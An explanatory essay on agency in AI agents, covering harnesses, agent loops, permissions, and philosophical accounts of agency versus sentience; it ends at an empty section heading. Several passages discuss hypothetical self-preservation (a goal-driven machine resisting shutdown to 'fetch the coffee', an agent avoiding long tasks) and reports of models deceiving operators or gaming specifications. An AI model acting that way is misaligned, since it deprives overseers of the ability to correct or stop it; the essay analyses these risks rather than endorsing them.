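# Agency in AI systems: why independent action may matter more than sentience, what counts as agency, and how fast it is growing

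## What do agency, autonomy and sentience mean for an AI system?

Agency is the capacity to pursue goals by choosing and carrying out actions that change an environment. People have it, and most animals have some. Since about 2023, software companies have tried to build it on top of large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude that produce text by predicting it piece by piece. An AI agent is such a model joined to software that lets it take actions, receive the results and continue towards a goal. These agents write and run code, operate web browsers and send messages, sometimes for hours without human supervision.

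Much of the public argument about advanced AI is about sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Some analysts think this is the wrong focus for predicting AI's effects on the world, because those effects depend on how well a system can act on its own over a long task and hardly at all on whether it feels anything. Critics doubt that acting and feeling can be separated so cleanly, or point out that a system that never acts can still change a great deal. An example is the quickest way to introduce the terms used in this dispute.

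### One request, two systems

Suppose a manager at a chain of shops types: find out why our sales fell and fix the report.

A chatbot passes that sentence to a language model and displays the reply. The reply may well be good. It might list the usual reasons for a fall in sales and explain how to repair a broken spreadsheet formula. But the model has no access to the company's files and its reply doesn't change them, so the manager has to make any fixes to the report.

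An AI agent handles the same sentence differently, even if it contains the same model. Software around the model sends it the request with a list of tools, which are operations the software can perform: list a folder, open a file, run a program. The model still only produces text, but now the text is a request to list the reports folder. The software lists the folder, adds the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. The model next outputs a request for the sales file, then a short program to add up sales by shop. The program crashes because somebody has renamed a column. The software adds the error message to the text, and the model outputs a corrected program, which runs. In this invented case, one shop closed in March, and the report also subtracts returned goods twice. The model then outputs a request to overwrite the report. The software stops and shows the manager the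 proposed change. After the manager approves it, the software saves the file and the model produces a closing message with the explanation.

Engineers call the software around the model the harness, or the scaffold. Liu (2026) writes in *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, a report for the United Nations University, that the harness stands between the model's output and any outside action, tracks state between model calls, restricts which actions can go ahead, and keeps memory and the means of recovery outside the model. The harness calls the model in a repeated cycle known as the agent loop. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* that each model call in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, produces either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call. After a tool call, the harness appends the output and queries the model again. One user request can lead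 to hundreds of tool calls, and keeping a plan coherent over that many steps is a separate problem.

The rule that made the software stop before overwriting the report is a permission. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* lists three settings that users of Claude can attach to an action: always allow, needs approval, block. Someone can let the agent read a calendar freely and still require approval before it sends an invitation. (That page uses "harness" narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails alone. Elsewhere Anthropic uses it for the whole system that processes inputs, manages tool calls and returns results, and the broad sense is the one to keep in mind here.)

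A chatbot produces only text to judge, but an agent's work has to be checked in its environment, which consists of the files, websites and databases its tools operate on. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent whose last message reports a successful booking. The outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

The same model can score much higher with a harness than without one. Liu cites an early demonstration on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved 48.1% of them by itself and 95.1% inside a loop that let it revise its work, beating the stronger GPT-4's score in one attempt. These models are old and the test is easy by current standards, but it is still misleading to quote a score like 95.1% for the model alone, because it measures the model and harness together.

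### Telling the words apart

Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without a person directing or approving its steps. Capability is how difficult a task the system can do, regardless of who starts it or acts on the result. Consciousness means having any subjective experience, whether pleasant, unpleasant or neutral. Sentience is narrower because it requires that some experiences feel good or bad. A creature that saw colours and heard sounds but never found anything pleasant or painful would be conscious but not sentient.

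These can all vary separately. A thermostat can run a house's heating all winter without anyone touching it, so it has a good deal of autonomy. But it has almost no agency, because it takes one measurement and has two responses, with a fixed link between them. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, say much the same of motion-sensitive light switches and single nerve cells, which start one of a fixed set of responses to a stimulus. Whether to call that "very little agency" or "none" is partly a matter of convenience. The chapter *Intelligent Agents*, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, treats "agent" as a tool for analysing systems. It gives the example of a pocket calculator, which can be described as an agent that chooses to display 4 when someone enters 2 + 2, although that description doesn't help anyone understand calculators.

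An AI system can be highly capable but have little agency. AlphaZero, built by DeepMind, learned chess and Go by playing against itself and reached championship level. It chooses moves by predicting how well they will turn out, so it has more agency than a thermostat, but it can act only on a board and could not, for example, rename a file. AlphaFold is a more extreme case. It is extraordinarily good at predicting the shapes of proteins, but as Chai and Railton observe, people do not usually count it as an agent, because it takes no action beyond the prediction.

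The passenger in a driverless taxi names the destination and the car does the rest, including emergency braking that leaves no time to consult anybody. In most current AI agents, as Chai and Railton describe them, people likewise set the end goal, and the system is free to form sub-goals and carry out plans. The programmer and writer Simon Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, argues that people have agency because they form their own goals and answer for what they do, and that AI agents can do neither. The definition used here requires only that a system choose its actions, whoever chose the goal. An accountant who works all day on tasks assigned by a manager still exercises agency, and it would be odd to hold software to a stricter standard. Willison's point about accountability is a good one, but it concerns responsibility, which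 is a separate question from agency.

A company pursues goals, owns property, signs contracts and can outlive everyone who works for it. Courts can fine it or break it up. Its employees have feelings, but few people would say that the company itself does. Chai and Railton use companies to argue that the law already deals with artificial agents without supposing that they have a unified psyche or moral emotions.

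A newborn puppy is the reverse case. Few people doubt that it feels cold and hunger, but it has little agency and even less capability. It can't see or hear, and although it can crawl towards warmth and suck, it soon dies if left alone.

Chai and Railton see little reason to think that existing AI agents have phenomenal consciousness, the philosophers' term for first-person experience such as sights, sounds and pains, though they add that very little is understood about what produces it. They think, however, that a system that builds a model of itself may have the beginnings of access consciousness, which is the ability to represent one's own mental states and use them to guide thought and action. On that evidence, the sales agent is more like the company than the puppy. Some philosophers would object that a thing without experiences cannot really have goals, and that objection needs its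 own argument.

The literature uses "autonomy" in two ways. In the Russell and Norvig chapter, a system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perceptions. Their example is the sphex wasp, which drags a caterpillar to her burrow, goes in to check the burrow, and comes out to fetch the caterpillar. If an experimenter moves the caterpillar a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back and checks again, and will do so dozens of times. She is fully autonomous in the sense used here, because nobody supervises her, but not in the textbook's sense. The same is true of a script that rebuilds a sales report every night. It runs unattended, but if somebody renames a column, it will crash every night until a person repairs it.

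An owner can also grant or withhold autonomy in the supervisory sense. A definition on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, distinguishes a rock, which lacks agency for internal reasons, from a child who lacks it for external reasons because adults allow the child no freedom to act. In the terms used here, the child has agency but lacks autonomy. The same is true of the sales agent if the manager insists on approving every command, since that changes only the agent's permissions and not the model or its tools.

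### Seven capacities

Chai and Railton, a computer scientist and a philosopher at the University of Michigan, divide "choosing and carrying out actions" into seven capacities. The sales agent example illustrates each one.

1. Representation: detecting and representing features of the environment, the system's own state and the behaviours open to it. The agent's running text contains the folder listing, the error message and the list of tools.
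2. Goal-directedness: having or acquiring goals and putting internal resources to work on them. The goal came from the manager, and each step bears on it.
3. Expectation: combining the previous two to assign an expected value to each available behaviour.
4. Decision-making: selecting and starting a behaviour by expected value or some other criterion. The model's output is a request for the sales file and not, say, for the holiday rota.
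5. Planning and self-monitoring: forming and carrying out sequences of actions over time. The agent totals the sales before it touches the report.
6. Learning: detecting that an outcome differs from what the system expected, and revising expectations. The crash leads to a corrected program.
7. Autonomy: exercising the other six more or less independently of outside control.

Expectation is the hardest of these to verify in a language model. AlphaZero computes an explicit evaluation of each position, which one could print out. The sales agent may have nothing comparable to inspect, so an observer has to infer from its behaviour that it rated some options higher than others. Learning may not last beyond a single run. The correction after the crash exists only in the running text, so the next run may well repeat the mistake unless the harness saves a note or someone retrains the model. Autonomy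 fits awkwardly in this list because a system may be able to work unattended while its owner does not allow it to.

Chai and Railton treat the capacities as dimensions, each a matter of degree, and call a system's position on all of them its agential profile. They set no threshold above which a system becomes an agent. A sponge larva has a low profile. It swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place to anchor, but it has only the precursor of a nervous system and cannot plan. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and starts up when it detects dust also has a low profile. Both still differ in kind from a speck of dust blown along the same path by a draught, because the best explanation of their movements involves a task. Chai and Railton say more sophisticated agency also involves capacities such as episodic memory, communication, joint planning and self-regulation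 by norms. Several groups have taken on the separate task of turning profiles into grades for real products.

### How the word came into AI

*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (Bent, 2025) traces "agent" in AI to a 1973 paper on the actor model, a way of organising programs. That paper described an actor as an active agent that plays a role on cue according to a script. In a 1984 interview reproduced by Willison (2025), Steve Jobs called the computers of the time tools that respond to requests. He predicted that computers would next become agents, as if a little person inside the box were anticipating what the user wanted, and expected this to mature by the early 1990s.

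The academic vocabulary had matured by then. Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (1995) taught a generation of students that an agent receives percepts from an environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. In the later edition's formal version, an agent function maps every possible percept sequence, meaning everything the agent has perceived so far, to an action, and a rational agent picks the action it can expect to score best on some measure of performance. This very broad definition covers people, robots and programs that read keystrokes and write files, and it doesn't require feeling. The chapter's main worked example was an automated taxi, described as still somewhat beyond existing technology.

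In the same year, the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings distinguished two notions of agency. The weak notion consists of autonomy, responsiveness, initiative and interaction with other agents. The stronger one adds human-like properties such as belief and intention. Bent recounts that they also warned that "agent" might become a "noise term" if its meaning was not discussed.

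Researchers in reinforcement learning gave the word "agent" a more exact meaning. In their field, a program tries actions in an environment and receives a number, the reward, that scores the results. An algorithm adjusts the program so that its later actions tend to bring more reward. The agent, such as AlphaZero, is the part that senses, acts and learns, and the environment is everything it interacts with.

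Bent describes early experiments that used language models as components of existing agents, for planning or for understanding instructions, before researchers let the model itself direct the actions. In November 2023 the developer Josh Bickett posted a joke, which Willison reproduces, in which a simpleton and a sage both define an AI agent as a language model in a loop with an objective, while an anxious character between them holds a textbook diagram. Most commercial systems of that time gave the model less control. Liu calls them workflows, in which a developer laid out the steps in code and the model handled some of them. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* made the distinction explicit in 2024, reserving "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. Developers had reason to be cautious, since Liu reports that the best agent built on GPT-4 completed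 14.41% of the tasks on WebArena, a test made of long tasks on realistic websites, against 78.24% for people.

Better models loosened this constraint. OpenAI released the command-line version of Codex in April 2025, and that July it added ChatGPT agent, which opens a real browser and operates web pages. ChatGPT can therefore be a chatbot or an agent, depending on a setting. In mid-2026, Chai and Railton ranked agents for coding, browsing and general computer use among the most commercially mature kinds, well ahead of robots. OpenAI now offers the open-source Codex harness to developers who want an agent inside their own software, such as a customer-support console.

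The meaning of "agent" has settled somewhat, at least among engineers. Willison, who once collected 211 definitions from readers on Twitter, decided in September 2025 that a language-model agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal" and that he could use the word without scare quotes. Bent also requires that the system measurably and persistently alter its environment, pursue a goal over multiple steps, and keep some record of the environment's state between interactions. The sales agent meets these criteria if its harness keeps the history, but a basic chatbot does not. Bent calls this property "agenticness" to avoid the philosophical weight of "agency". Companies have used looser definitions. In October 2025, Willison (2025) added one from OpenAI's press material to his collection, which defined an agent as a system that "can do work independently on behalf of the user" and is broad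 enough to include a washing machine.

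## Why might agency matter more for AI's impact than sentience?

Suppose that before connecting the agent to the company's files, the manager in the sales example can learn either whether the agent will stop for approval before it changes anything or whether it feels anything. Knowing whether it will stop for approval is clearly more useful for predicting what will happen to the files. Those who think agency matters more than sentience for AI's impact believe this is generally true. Their argument has three premises.

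1. A system affects the world through what it does.
2. Its capabilities, goals and access explain what it does, whether or not it feels anything.
3. Acting independently over long tasks removes the human check between steps, and multiplies the number and reach of the system's actions.

The conclusion is that agency predicts a system's impact and sentience does not.

"Access" means the files, accounts, machines and people a system can reach. Producing text counts as doing something, so the argument covers chatbots too, although a chatbot's text has no effect until somebody reads it.

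The word "predicts" needs some care. Among animals, feeling and acting tend to go together, so a biologist who learned that an unfamiliar creature was sentient would also learn something about what it could do. The argument is compatible with that. Its claim is that sentience adds nothing once the other facts are known, which in the notation of probability is:

P(effects | capabilities, goals, access, sentience) = P(effects | capabilities, goals, access)

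Agency is already among the factors that determine an AI's impact, because it consists largely of having a goal and being able to plan, act and correct mistakes in pursuit of it. Permission to work unattended also counts, as a form of access.

The argument depends most on the second premise, because it is the only one that rules out sentience as a factor. The first is nearly a truism. If the third turned out to be exaggerated, the case for agency would be weaker, but sentience would still be irrelevant. Researchers can test the third premise by observing what agents do, whereas the second involves consciousness, and nobody knows how to settle the basic questions about that.

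Some definitions of agency include effects on the world, which makes the claim that agency predicts impact partly circular. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) counts the ability to affect the world directly as one part of agency, along with goal-directedness, autonomy, long-term planning and acting for reasons. The definition used here has a milder form of the same problem because it includes actions that change an environment. Finding out whether agency predicts impact in practice would require measuring planning and independence in a test where nothing is at stake, then checking whether the systems with higher scores have larger effects in use.

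### Competence and consciousness

Stuart Russell defends the second premise with a thought experiment in *Human Compatible* (2019). An analyst has to judge whether a program threatens humanity. The analyst reads the code and finds that the program, when run, will devise and carry out a plan to wipe out humanity, much as chess software works out how to beat its opponent. Then the analyst learns that the running program will also be conscious. Russell thinks this should not change the prediction, because the analyst based it on the code. In his view, "it's competence, not consciousness, that matters," so films in which machines mysteriously become conscious and start to hate people miss the point.

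Russell's example works even if consciousness has effects. If the program's consciousness influenced its next move, it would do so through the running of the code, so the analyst would already have counted that influence.

Nobody can analyse a language model this way. It consists of billions of numbers adjusted by training, and engineers mostly find out what it will do by running it. Someone who has to predict its behaviour from samples will have gaps in their knowledge, and might hope to fill some of them by knowing whether the system feels anything. Russell also says, in the same passage, that we know nothing about consciousness, which is hard to reconcile with his claim that no behaviour requires it. The thought experiment supports a narrower claim, that a person who fully understood the mechanism could predict what the system will do without asking whether it feels anything.

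A machine with a goal may resist being switched off even if it has no fear of death or desire to live. Bariach (2026), in *Why AI Doesn't Need A 'Mind' To Matter*, repeats Russell's well-known line that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A robot sent for coffee will not complete its task if somebody switches it off on the way. If it plans well enough, it may treat staying switched on as one of the steps to getting the coffee.

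Bariach, who researches AI governance at Oxford, similarly concludes that as far as consequences go, "the shell may be enough," meaning that an AI agent's behaviour may matter even without a mind behind it. He draws on Gilbert Ryle, the British philosopher who coined the phrase "the ghost in the machine" in 1949 to attack the idea that a mind is a separate thing alongside the body. Someone who watches a cricket match and looks for the team spirit as an extra item on the field, besides the players and what they do, has misunderstood the term. Bariach thinks people make the same mistake when they search for a mind behind an AI agent's behaviour.

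Bariach's evidence is a series of failed predictions. People thought only creatures with minds could do arithmetic, play chess and Go, or use language fluently, and machines then did each of these things. This record partly supports him, but it includes only abilities that machines have already acquired, so it can't guarantee that they will acquire the rest. Bariach leaves open whether AI will master causal reasoning, long-range planning and continual learning. His argument also depends on the machines having had no experiences, which is safe to assume about a calculator but less certain for a language model.

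Bariach also acknowledges that Ryle's approach lost ground from the 1950s, when cognitive scientists showed that different internal mechanisms can produce the same behaviour and that a mind can hold beliefs it never acts on. This makes it hard to judge agents by their conduct alone, because two agents with identical records could have different goals and could behave differently once their circumstances change. An evaluator therefore has good reason to look inside an agent for its goals and its representation of the situation, which the second premise already covers. Whether the agent also feels anything is a separate question, though Bariach concedes that inner states would affect how people explain its behaviour.

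Goals that look harmless can also lead to harm. *The Battle for Autonomy in the Age of Illusions*, a post on Springer Nature's community site, compares an AI agent to a genie that grants wishes literally. A user might ask the agent to increase engagement or reduce costs without telling it not to exploit vulnerable people, because that seems obvious. The post is an opinion piece with no data, but its list of what a system needs to cause harm (a goal, access, speed, persuasive language and weak boundaries) is close to the second premise.

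### What independence adds

Capability, goals and access would give a reason to worry about competent AI in general. The third premise makes the argument specifically about agency.

Suppose that 1% of an agent's steps are harmful mistakes, that these occur independently, and that a person who reviews every step catches 90% of them. Over 200 steps, the chance that at least one mistake gets through is about 18% with the reviewer and 87% without. But if each approval takes 30 seconds, reviewing 200 steps takes 100 minutes, so one person could supervise only four or five such tasks in a working day. If a company drops the approvals, only its computing budget limits how many agents it can run at once.

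The real difference is probably smaller than this. Agents can notice and repair some of their own mistakes, as the sales agent did when its program crashed, and a tired reviewer will approve things without reading them. People can also inspect the finished work, though that is little help once a payment or an email has gone out.

Users accept these risks because they would otherwise have to do most of the work themselves. Chai and Railton point out that a person often cannot specify every step in advance, especially when conditions are uncertain, so an agent's usefulness depends on its freedom to find its own means. In their account, the same freedom also creates the risk, because it reduces human oversight. They expect this problem to become more pressing as AI systems pilot vehicles, make financial trades and regulate potentially dangerous industrial processes.

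They also claim that agency makes systems more intelligent, which Russell and Bariach do not argue. Acting on an expectation tests it, so a system that acts can learn things that a passive one can't. AlphaZero's developers report that its play improved as they removed human input. If agency does make systems more intelligent, it increases their impact in two ways, by letting them use the capabilities they have and by helping them gain new ones. The second effect is more plausible for AlphaZero than for today's office agents. AlphaZero could play game after game against itself, with a clear result each time and no harm done by losing. An agent that repairs sales reports gets far less feedback and may not retain it after the run.

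Reaching many people can also make up for a system's lack of intelligence. Russell's example is the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, which aren't especially clever but influence billions of people. He argues that an algorithm designed to maximise clicks will learn to change users' preferences to make them more predictable, and that people with extreme political views tend to be easier to predict. He even blames such algorithms for a resurgence of fascism. How much they contributed is disputed, but if he is even partly right, a system can have enormous effects without feelings or much planning. This supports the second premise, but it weakens the case that only agency matters, because the algorithms' influence comes mainly from their access to an audience.

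### Agency without intelligence

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford and Bologna, goes further than Russell by arguing that AI can be an agent without intelligence as well as without consciousness. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023), he holds that language models do not think, reason or understand, and that they use statistics to achieve what people achieve by grasping meaning. He writes that we "have liberated agency from intelligence". He counts ChatGPT as an agent, of a kind no earlier culture had met, because it can improve its behaviour through training. A sea wave, in his comparison, affects the shore but cannot learn to do so better.

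Russell thinks intelligence is what makes AI dangerous, but much of his disagreement with Floridi is about what "intelligence" means. Russell calls a machine intelligent to the extent that it can be expected to achieve its objectives by acting. Floridi calls the same success agency and keeps "intelligence" for understanding. PhilTech Talks' *Russell and Floridi on Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, the abstract of a talk comparing the two, notes that both define AI in terms of agency.

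Part of the dispute is about facts, though. Floridi thought in 2023 that their lack of understanding made language models brittle, and gave the example of ChatGPT failing to name the only daughter of Laura's mother. If a lack of understanding limits what a system can do, it also limits the system's impact. His examples come from the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, so they are not much use for judging current models. He has kept the general thesis. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of a later lecture of his, again describes systems that solve problems and shape outcomes without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. He proposes asking what kind of agents these systems are instead of debating whether they really think.

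Floridi's thesis that AI systems act without understanding gives only limited support to the argument that agency matters more than sentience. Feeling doesn't require much intelligence, as newborn puppies show, so a system that acts without understanding might still feel something, and its feelings might affect what it does.

Some philosophers object to calling AI systems agents. Wong (2025) complains that Floridi, like Russell and Norvig in their textbook, assumes that artificial systems can act. *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* disputes that the models lack intelligence but also doubts that they are agents, and would reserve the term for things that actions can be "up to". This dispute matters less for predicting impact than it seems to. If software overwrites a company's accounts without anybody's approval, the accounts are just as wrong whether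 or not the overwriting counts as an action. Whether the system is an agent in the full sense matters for other questions, such as whom to blame.

### The institutions around quasi-agents

In *The Wrong Question?*, Thierry Poibeau is concerned with how people organise themselves around AI systems more than with predicting what the systems will do. He accepts that machine consciousness is a legitimate philosophical problem but argues that it draws attention away from the institutions people are already building around systems they treat as quasi-agents. He sees a contradiction in those institutions, because people describe the systems as autonomous agents but govern them as artifacts that will always remain under control.

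A software company might advertise its sales agent as a digital employee that needs no supervision, while its terms state that the customer controls the agent at all times. If the agent overwrote the wrong report at three in the morning, the terms would make the customer's manager responsible, even though the manager was asleep and nobody was controlling the agent in any ordinary sense. Knowing whether the agent was conscious would not help to decide who should pay.

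Poibeau's version of the argument applies even if agents aren't very capable, because a mediocre agent can still make it unclear who is responsible if a company treats it as an employee. The argument also assumes that time spent on consciousness takes time away from governance. That is plausible but hard to verify, because the same people could work on both, or those who lost interest in consciousness might not turn to contract law.

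Bariach complains that when researchers describe a model as deceiving its operators or fighting for survival, the risk gets publicity partly because the words imply a mind. Specification gaming, in which a system meets its stated objective through an unintended shortcut, sounds duller and gets less attention, although he thinks it often underlies the more sensational behaviour. He also warns that talk of agency, including from his own side, can obscure the people who chose to design and deploy the system.

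### When people believe the machine is conscious

A system that seems conscious can affect people a great deal even if it feels nothing. In 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, as chief executive of Microsoft AI, popularised the phrase "seemingly conscious AI" for such systems. He feared that many people would come to believe these systems had experiences and would campaign for their rights, and he urged companies not to build AI that gives this impression. If he is right, belief in AI consciousness will have large effects on law and politics.

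People readily attribute minds to AI. Bariach cites behavioural science findings that people use themselves as the template when they attribute mental states to non-human things. When AI agents began posting to one another on the social network Moltbook, The Spectator asked whether AI had finally developed consciousness. Such beliefs can lead to attachment. They can also cause practical errors, because someone who assumes that an agent reasons like a person may predict its behaviour badly.

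The reply is that all these effects come from the appearance of consciousness. If two companion chatbots produce the same words in the same voice, but only one has experiences, their users will grow equally fond of them and sign the same petitions. Users respond to design choices, such as whether the chatbot remembers them or talks about its feelings, and the company can change those without knowing whether the chatbot experiences anything.

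This reply would be weaker if scientists developed a reliable test for sentience. Sentient systems would be more likely to test positive, and a positive result would change how people treated them, so sentience would help to predict a system's impact. No such test exists for AI at present. A mistaken positive result would also have much the same social effects as a correct one, at least until somebody found the mistake.

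The objection is stronger against the other half of the conclusion. A companion chatbot with no tools and no long tasks has little agency, but it could change how millions of people spend their evenings. People forecasting AI's effects should therefore consider both how conscious a system seems and how much agency it has. The two may well reinforce each other, since a system that starts conversations and pursues its own projects gives people more reason to suspect it has a mind.

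### If consciousness changed behaviour

Feelings seem to affect what people do. People born unable to feel pain tend to injure themselves, because nothing makes them pull a hand off a hot stove or rest a broken ankle. If feelings had a comparable effect in AI systems, then capabilities, goals and access might not be enough to explain what those systems do, and the second premise would be false.

Defenders of the premise can answer that pain guides behaviour by carrying information and setting priorities, and that engineers can build something that does the same. A robot with a heat sensor and a rule for withdrawing its hand will avoid the stove. Russell describes the brain's reward system in these terms, as a signal that links good and bad stimuli to behaviour, and notes its resemblance to reinforcement learning. This leaves open whether the robot feels anything, but someone who knows about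 the sensor and the rule can predict the hand's movement either way.

How well this answer works depends on what consciousness is. If consciousness has no effect on behaviour, the premise holds. If it is a particular way of organising information, a conscious system may well have abilities that other systems lack. Evaluators should still be able to detect those abilities by testing what the system can do, without referring to consciousness. Chai and Railton leave some room for this possibility, since they list affect among the capacities involved in more sophisticated agency. If affect has to be felt, the most developed agents would also be sentient, and agency and sentience would increase together.

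The difficult case is when consciousness makes a difference that tests don't reveal. Two agents might have the same tools, instructions and evaluation scores, but one of them finds long tasks unpleasant. They behave alike for months, until a task arrives that is longer than any in the evaluations and the agent that dislikes long tasks looks for a way to stop. Someone who had known about the unpleasantness would have predicted this better. One could fairly reply that the agent had a hidden goal of avoiding long tasks, and that the second premise mentions goals. But then the premise is safe only if "goals" is read broadly, and evidence about feelings could sometimes be evidence about goals.

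Nobody has shown that feelings are needed to explain any AI system's behaviour. Until someone does, it seems reasonable for forecasters to spend most of their effort testing what an agent can do, what it is trying to achieve and what it has access to. A model's report of distress is still worth investigating, because it may point to a tendency those tests missed.

### Effects on the world and duties to the system

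"Impact" here means effects outside the system. If the sales agent could suffer, a thousand runs a night would produce the same corrected spreadsheets and perhaps a great deal of misery that wouldn't appear in the company's files. It is reasonable to leave that misery out of a forecast about the company, but ignoring it when deciding whether to run the agent would be a serious moral mistake.

Russell makes the same distinction in an endnote to his thought experiment. He writes that consciousness certainly affects how much moral consideration people should give machines, and that if people ever learned to build conscious machines, or to detect that they had done so, they would face moral issues for which they are largely unprepared. Bariach likewise thinks that inner states in AI would require people to rethink ethics. Forecasts of an agent's effects cannot settle whether it must be conscious,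 or what would make it a moral patient, a being whose interests count for their own sake.

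## Can a system be an agent without being conscious?

Most accounts of agency allow a system to be an agent without being conscious, although their proponents disagree about whether any present AI system qualifies. The usual example is a bacterium, which swims towards nutrients and away from harmful substances, correcting its course on the way. Hardly anyone thinks it is aware of doing this. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency* (Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore, 2025) counts bacteria as agents and concludes that basic agency does not require consciousness. But it also denies that systems like ChatGPT have even basic agency, although ChatGPT can write a working program. Whether it makes sense to count bacteria as agents but not ChatGPT depends on what makes something an agent, and there are four main accounts of that.

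### Pursuing a goal

On the functional account, a system is an agent if it pursues a goal and adapts its behaviour to the circumstances, regardless of what it is made of or whether it feels anything. This report uses a definition of this kind.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of this approach. He distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do. One can apply the laws of physics (the physical stance), assume that the thing will work as its designer intended (the design stance), or consider what a rational being with certain beliefs and desires would do (the intentional stance). Tracing the voltages in a chess computer would take far too long, but a person who assumes that the program knows the rules and wants to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen. Dennett held that if such predictions work reliably, there is no further question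 about whether the program really has beliefs and desires. People treat animals the same way. Someone whose dog scratches at the door concludes that it wants to go out, without first settling whether dogs are conscious.

Organised groups can be agents in this sense too, as the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have argued. Suppose a chain of shops has three directors and a rule to close a shop if, and only if, it is losing money and its lease is cheap to end. One director thinks both conditions are true of a particular shop. Another thinks it is losing money but the lease would be expensive to end. The third thinks the lease is cheap to end but the shop is profitable. If the board votes on each condition separately, both pass by two votes to one, so the company closes the shop even though two of its three directors think it should stay open. We can explain this decision without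 supposing that the company has experiences of its own.

Still, conscious people do all of a company's thinking, so the example shows only that an agent need not have a mind of its own. The bacterium is better evidence that there could be agency with no consciousness anywhere in the system.

The functional account may also count too many things as agents. A rock rolling down a hill behaves as if it wanted to reach the bottom. Dennett answers that saying the rock wants something adds nothing to what physics already predicts, whereas saying the chess program wants to win makes it much easier to predict. But then agency depends partly on who is making the prediction, because a being that could trace every voltage could predict the program's moves without thinking of it as wanting anything.

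### Acting for a reason

Walking downstairs is something a person does, while falling downstairs is something that happens to them. In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe explained the difference by the kind of answer each allows to the question "Why?" Someone who walked down can give a reason, such as wanting some milk, but someone who fell can only give a cause, such as a loose carpet. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in the 1960s that a reason consists of a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, which together cause the action. He also held that a person can be the agent of something they didn't intend. For example, a man who deliberately empties his cup, thinking it contains tea, is the agent of the spilling even if it turns out to be coffee, but he isn't the agent if it spills because somebody jogs his arm.

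The best argument for this intentional account is that some adaptive, goal-directed behaviour plainly isn't action. People start sweating when they are too hot and stop when they have cooled down, but sweating isn't something they do in the way that opening a window is. Defenders of the functional account have to explain this difference or accept that the body's cooling system is a small agent within the person.

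On this account, whether an agent must be conscious depends on what beliefs and desires are. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) describes two views. On the first, a belief is any state that represents how things are and plays the right part in guiding behaviour, and a desire is any state that does the same for how things ought to be. A machine could have both without feeling anything. On the second, having a belief or desire must feel like something, so a system without consciousness has neither and therefore never acts.

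John Searle's 1980 Chinese room thought experiment can make the second view more appealing. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for producing correct Chinese sentences, without understanding them. Searle thought computers were in the same position and that a machine could think only if it had the same causal powers as a brain. If so, a coding agent that outputs "the column has a new name" has no belief about the column. The standard reply is that the whole room might understand Chinese even if the person, who is only one part of it, does not. A coding agent can also open the file and get an error if it has the name wrong, though Searle would have answered that the error message is just more symbols.

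The intentional account fits simpler creatures poorly. Pacherie (2026) observes in *Agency* that philosophers who start from human intentional action struggle to give a positive account of more elementary forms of agency. Davidson held that only creatures with language have beliefs, which would mean that a dog fetching its lead does not act for a reason. It seems more sensible to treat action for reasons as a developed form of agency than as the only form.

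### Having goals of one's own

If a thermostat fails to keep a room at 20 degrees, the room gets cold but nothing bad happens to the thermostat. The target matters only to the people in the room. But a bacterium dies if it fails to find food, and on the biological account this is why finding food is the bacterium's own goal.

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) turned this idea into a definition. An agent must be distinct from its surroundings, be the source of its activity, and regulate that activity by some norm, a standard that it can meet or fail to meet. The activity must also help to keep the agent going. According to the paper, even very simple precursors of cells can meet these conditions. *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran, 2025) traces agency from such protocells to human autonomy, and locates its basis in systems far from equilibrium. A hot cup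 of tea reaches equilibrium with the room as it cools, but an organism would die if it reached equilibrium with its surroundings, so it has to keep working to avoid it.

This explains where standards of success come from, which the functional account leaves open. It also allows Formosa and his co-authors to count bacteria as agents but not ChatGPT. They argue that present AI systems optimise objectives that people specified, do not learn from experience in real time, and lack a body through which to engage with their surroundings. On their view, the design of these systems only makes them appear to pursue goals. Full autonomous agency, they say, requires still more, including the ability to examine and revise one's own values. They compare present AI systems to people who grew up under oppression, because others imposed the systems' "values" through training.

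Part of Formosa and colleagues' case is out of date. It relies on Floridi's 2023 description of ChatGPT as a system that responds mechanically to prompts, which doesn't fit an agent that reads an error message and rewrites its program halfway through a task. "Pre-programmed" is also a poor description of behaviour that comes from training and often surprises the developers. Their point about whose goals these are is harder to dismiss, because the sales agent's goal came from its manager and its general tendencies came from its developer. But bacteria got their tendency to seek food from evolution, so if goals from outside don't count, bacteria wouldn't be agents either.

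Defenders of the biological account can reply that agency depends on whether pursuing a goal keeps the agent in existence, not on where the goal came from. But this test excludes some good candidates. In a film that the biologist David Rogers made in the late 1950s, a neutrophil, a kind of immune cell, chases a zigzagging bacterium between red blood cells and eats it (Templeton Foundation, 2023). This looks like agency if anything at that scale does. Yet neutrophils often die soon after eating bacteria, and the body they belong to benefits instead.

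The biological account doesn't require consciousness and, despite its name, it may not require life. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde say their conditions are not restricted to living organisms. An AI agent that sold its services and used the money to pay for the computers it ran on would be helping to sustain itself. Formosa and his co-authors likewise allow that a future AI system could be an agent without being conscious.

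### Being treated as an agent

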